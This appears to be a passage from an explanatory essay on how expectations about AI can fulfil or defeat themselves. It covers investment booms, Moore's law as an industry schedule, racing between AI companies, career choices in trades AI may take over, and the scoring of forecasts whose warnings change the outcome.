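Here t is the number of years that have passed and h is how fast investors learn at the start. If they begin by expecting five extra percentage points and h is 0.05, they still expect four extra points after five years. If h is 0.5, they expect only 1.4. Capital has to grow by 11% to reach the threshold, which takes about 11 years at 1% a year. If it gets there before investors lose faith, valuations come down but the equipment stays. If investors lose faith first, prices crash and the economy shrinks back to where it started.

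The July revision adds what Caballero calls a learning speed limit. If investors learn fast enough, no feasible amount of initial optimism can move the economy to the high state. In this model, better forecasters could therefore prevent a boom that would have raised wages.

In the newer versions, the expectation of a richer economy with much more AI comes true, but the investors' belief is not really self-fulfilling, because the extra return they expected never arrives. The owners of capital cut their spending to pay for the boom, and they lose money when valuations fall. Wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails, but this follows from Caballero's assumption that companies add enough ordinary machines alongside AI to keep workers as productive as before. A translator whose employer buys only AI might earn less.

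### Does the model fit the AI boom?

The spending is large enough to matter. Caballero's May draft cites an estimate that planned American data centres, with their power supply and computers, could cost $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032. That is about 2.8% of GDP a year, compared with 2.4% for the railways when the United States built them. The fall in bond yields around AI model releases fits the last step of the model, but it has several other explanations.

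The link between share prices and investment is less certain. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have paid for data centres mostly out of profits from their other businesses, so they could keep investing for some time after their share prices fell. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors, who can decide to stop funding them. The large companies are also becoming more exposed. One projection that Goswami cites put their investment at 94% of the cash left after dividends and share buybacks.

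A bigger problem is that AI equipment wears out quickly. Caballero assumes, for illustration, that 5% of capital wears out each year, while Wachter and Wachter assumed that companies replace 25% of their AI equipment annually. If 25% of all capital wore out each year and the other numbers stayed the same, the high state would disappear, because the equipment would not earn enough to pay for its replacement. The May draft acknowledges that fast obsolescence can have this effect.

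People who expect the AI boom to leave something useful behind often compare it to the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s. Goswami reports that 85–95% of it was unused at the peak and that many of its owners went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and later carried cheap internet traffic. Data-centre buildings and power lines might last too, but most of the chips will not, so the companies would have to keep buying new ones after their investors lost their optimism.

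### Moore's law as a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach about 65,000 by 1975. His prediction was roughly right, and he then revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. According to *2015*, a page from the Computer History Museum's history of the chip, chip companies came to see this pace as one they had to match to stay ahead of competitors.

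Such a forecast is useful because no chipmaker can produce a new generation of chips alone. It needs finer printing equipment from one company and purer materials from another, and they all have to start work years ahead. A supplier that finishes a year early has no buyers yet, and one that finishes a year late delays everyone else. A date they all expect helps them finish together, even if there was no strong reason to choose it.

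Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Intel spread the expectation deliberately. Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the right equipment and materials, so Moore and his closest colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up national and then international roadmaps of what the industry needed to develop and by when. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, had begun planning through industry-wide workshops in June 1987, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Slides from 2004 on the website of JEITA, a Japanese electronics industry association, call Moore's law an "unofficial schedule for introduction of new technology".

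In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven reports that Moore eventually came to think his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". But van Gerven asks whether the progress would have happened anyway. Smaller components made chips cheaper and faster, so companies had good reason to shrink them even without a law. Moore also based his forecast on several years of growth that came before anyone could have planned around the forecast.

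*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) calls the law a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that scarcely anyone had published research on its causes. The best evidence that the law's schedule influenced progress may be that the time between generations of manufacturing technology fell from about three years to two in the 1990s, after the industry started to share roadmaps. Competition was also increasing, though, and may explain part of the change. In the 2010s Intel released one generation of chips several years late, although the whole industry had known the schedule. Moore's law probably made progress steadier and somewhat faster, but only while engineers could solve the problems in the time allowed.

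Expectations about AI could coordinate the industry's suppliers in a similar way. An electricity company has to decide years ahead whether to build for a data centre's needs in 2030, and if it doesn't believe the forecast, the AI company may not get the power it needs. But AI research has no shared roadmap that sets out which problems have to be solved by when, and nobody promises to deliver a part by the date when METR's time horizon is due to double.

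### Promises and theories that people act on

In the 1990s the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Researchers make the promise to win support. Funders and companies then plan around it, and the researchers have to deliver. A company that ignores the technology has to explain itself to its shareholders. In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed a growing body of such work, known as the sociology of expectations. Its main idea is that expectations help to build a technology by attracting money and by giving people who have never met a shared idea of what to work on. Expectations can also damage a field when disappointed funders leave it after the hype.

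The review also discussed MacKenzie's observation that the people closest to a technology are often less sure of it than those who fund or use it. AI seems to be an exception, since Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does.

MacKenzie studied a theory in finance that changed the prices it described. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a formula for the value of an option, which is the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago began to carry sheets of prices calculated with the formula. If an option cost $5 but was listed at $4 on the sheet, they sold it, which pushed the price down towards $4. The formula became more accurate partly because traders used it, an effect that MacKenzie calls *performativity*. After the stock market crash of 1987, traders charged more for protection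 against another crash, and prices moved away from the formula again.

An option is worth whatever traders will pay for it, so a theory that changes how they value it also changes the price. A widely used method for valuing AI companies could affect share prices in the same way. The method could affect the AI itself only by changing how much money the companies can raise.

### Racing because a rival might

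Merton mentioned two countries that each believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself in defence, the other sees this as a threat and arms too, and the preparations help to cause the war. AI companies might similarly hurry because they expect their rivals to. The table gives made-up values for how well a company does in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
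| Company races | 8 | 4 |

The company is better off being careful if its rival is careful, and racing if its rival races. If it puts the chance that the rival will race at p, being careful is worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, so racing is the better choice once p is above one in three. The company may therefore race even if it thinks the rival will probably be careful, because it loses twice as much by being left behind as by hurrying for no reason. Biggs makes the same point about bank runs. Savers lose little by withdrawing their money from a sound bank, but could lose everything by waiting for better evidence about an unsound one.

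Goswami describes the AI investment race differently, as a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that heavy investment is the best choice for each large company whatever the others do, because falling behind could destroy it, while overinvesting would only cost money. In the table, this would mean changing the 8 to something above 10, such as 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever a company expected its rival to do. If Goswami is right, the expectation of a race is not self-fulfilling, and stopping the race would require a binding agreement or a law, because convincing companies that their rivals would slow down wouldn't be enough.

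Recent behaviour doesn't settle which description is right. OpenAI's training pause in September is hard to explain if racing is always the best choice, since the company didn't know whether its rivals were being as careful. But the pauses so far have been short, and spending on data centres has kept growing. Companies may see spending as a race they can't leave, but have more freedom over when to train a model.

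Governments have raced over AI before. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, partly because they feared that Japan would get ahead, so the expectation of a race helped to create one. The American military planned to spend about $1 billion over a decade. But none of the programmes produced anything close to human reasoning, and by the early 1990s much of the enthusiasm had gone.

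American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that politicians in Washington have accepted the industry's claim that AGI would greatly speed up productivity growth, and have come close to letting the industry write its own rules. Light regulation could speed up AI development, so the belief might partly make itself true. However, the politicians might have favoured light regulation anyway, and the article is a commentary, not a study of how they made their decisions.

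### Leaving a trade that AI may take

Students who expect AI to take over translation may choose another subject. Any resulting shortage of translators could make the expectation come true or prove it wrong, depending on how employers respond.

Suppose a trade needs 1,000 new workers a year, and AI will reduce this to 800 by the time today's students graduate. If half of the usual 1,000 students stay away because they expect AI to take the jobs, there will be 500 graduates for 800 jobs, and employers will have to raise pay, say from $60,000 to $80,000. If an AI system can do the job for $70,000, employers now have a reason to buy it, and the students who stayed away were right, partly because their absence raised pay. If no AI system can do the job at any price, the graduates earn a third more, and the students who stayed away made a mistake.

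There is good evidence that career choices can make the expectations behind them false. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman found that American students crowded into engineering when starting salaries were high. They graduated together about four years later, which pushed salaries down, and fewer students then enrolled. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. Hospitals were still short of radiologists years later, and the shortage would have been worse if medical schools had taken his advice.

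Suzusho's *AI Investment and Economic Growth* models how low expectations of AI could confirm themselves. Companies need to invest a minimum amount before AI is useful to them, and the investment pays off only if workers have the right skills. If workers don't expect companies to invest, they have little reason to learn the skills, and companies then have little reason to invest. This is only a theory, and researchers lack large-scale evidence that people are leaving fields because of AI and that this speeds up automation. The experiments on training and career plans show only the first step, that information about automation can change what people intend to do.

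Employers could also create a shortage of experienced workers. If a company hires no juniors in 2026 because it expects AI to do senior work by 2035, it will have few experienced people in 2035 and may have to rely on AI whether or not AI is good enough. IBM's decision to triple its entry-level hiring avoids that risk.

### What belief can't do

Optimism can attract funding for more researchers and computers, but it can't make a technical problem easy. In an experiment that Biggs describes, a false ranking changed what people listened to, but not completely. A music website showed visitors how often others had downloaded each song, and at one point the researchers secretly reversed the ranking. The least popular songs became much more popular and the favourites became less so, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

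A forecast can speed up AI and still be wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2036 if everyone expected it in 2040, and for each year earlier that people expect it, extra funding makes it arrive 0.3 years sooner. If everyone expects AGI in 2030, it arrives in 2033, which is three years sooner than it otherwise would have but three years later than forecast. In this example, only a forecast of about mid-2034 would come true.

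The 0.3 is invented, but there are good reasons to think the real figure is below one. Doubling the funding rarely doubles the speed of research, because the best people and ideas are already in use and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The figure could be higher if AI does much of the research, since money could then buy more researchers almost at once. Even then, experiments would need computing power, and new chip factories take years to build.

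### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A *self-defeating expectation* fails to come true because people act on it. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote, but it may matter more for AI than the self-fulfilling kind. Many of the best-known forecasts are warnings, and the people who make them hope to be wrong. If a government reads that AI will cause mass unemployment or escape human control, and acts in time to prevent it, the forecast will look mistaken.

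Forecasters are hard to score when their forecasts change the outcome. Suppose one says there is a 30% chance of a disaster by 2030, which is correct if nobody acts. The warning leads to new safety rules, which cut the chance to 5%, and no disaster happens. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that didn't happen as zero. The forecaster gets 0.09, where lower is better, and a rival who said 5% gets 0.0025. The rival looks far more accurate, although the 5% was only correct because people acted on the first forecaster's warning.

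Forecasters could excuse any false alarm by claiming that their warning prevented the harm. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that at least some of the work was unnecessary.

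Forecasters can help by stating their assumptions in advance. The AI Futures Project did this in November, when it made an exception for a deliberate slowdown in its forecast for 2027. If companies or governments slow development, a later date shouldn't count as an ordinary miss. A forecaster can go further and give two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't. Only one can be scored, but readers can see how much difference the forecaster thought action would make.

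A warning can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent many years warning that AGI could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping the AI company DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been partly teasing, but a warning that a technology could be dangerously powerful can attract investors to it.

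### Telling self-fulfilment from foresight

If investors expected rapid AI progress, paid for it and then got it, they either predicted it or caused it. Experiments are the clearest way to tell which. In schools, researchers have told teachers that certain pupils had unusual potential, when those pupils had in fact been chosen at random. Under the best conditions, according to Biggs, 63% of them later scored above their classmates' median on an intelligence test, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So false expectations can become self-fulfilling, but teachers' expectations in ordinary schools are mostly accurate to begin with, because they match what pupils have already achieved.

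Researchers can't assign optimism to AI companies at random, but they can look for events that resemble random assignment. For example, an AI company might lose its funding because its main backer made bad investments in property. If the company then fell behind similar companies that had kept their backers, this would show that money made a real difference to progress, and that the beliefs that bring money in could too. Researchers could also copy the studies of bank failures and check whether the AI projects that attracted the most money were already doing better before it arrived. If they were, investors had probably recognised good projects.

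A useful forecast would separate how much companies will spend from what a given amount of spending will achieve. Suppose a forecaster expects a company to spend $10 billion on a model that will score 80% on a benchmark. The company spends $20 billion, and the model scores 80%. The forecaster was right about the score but overestimated what $10 billion would achieve, and the extra money made up the difference. If excitement about the forecast helped to raise that money, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling.

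METR's study of Anthropic allows a rough version of this check. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not sped up the company's progress. This counts against the simplest self-fulfilling explanation, in which optimistic investors paid for ever larger training runs and progress followed. But investors' money also pays for experiments, researchers and the AI systems that help them, so investors' optimism may still have contributed.
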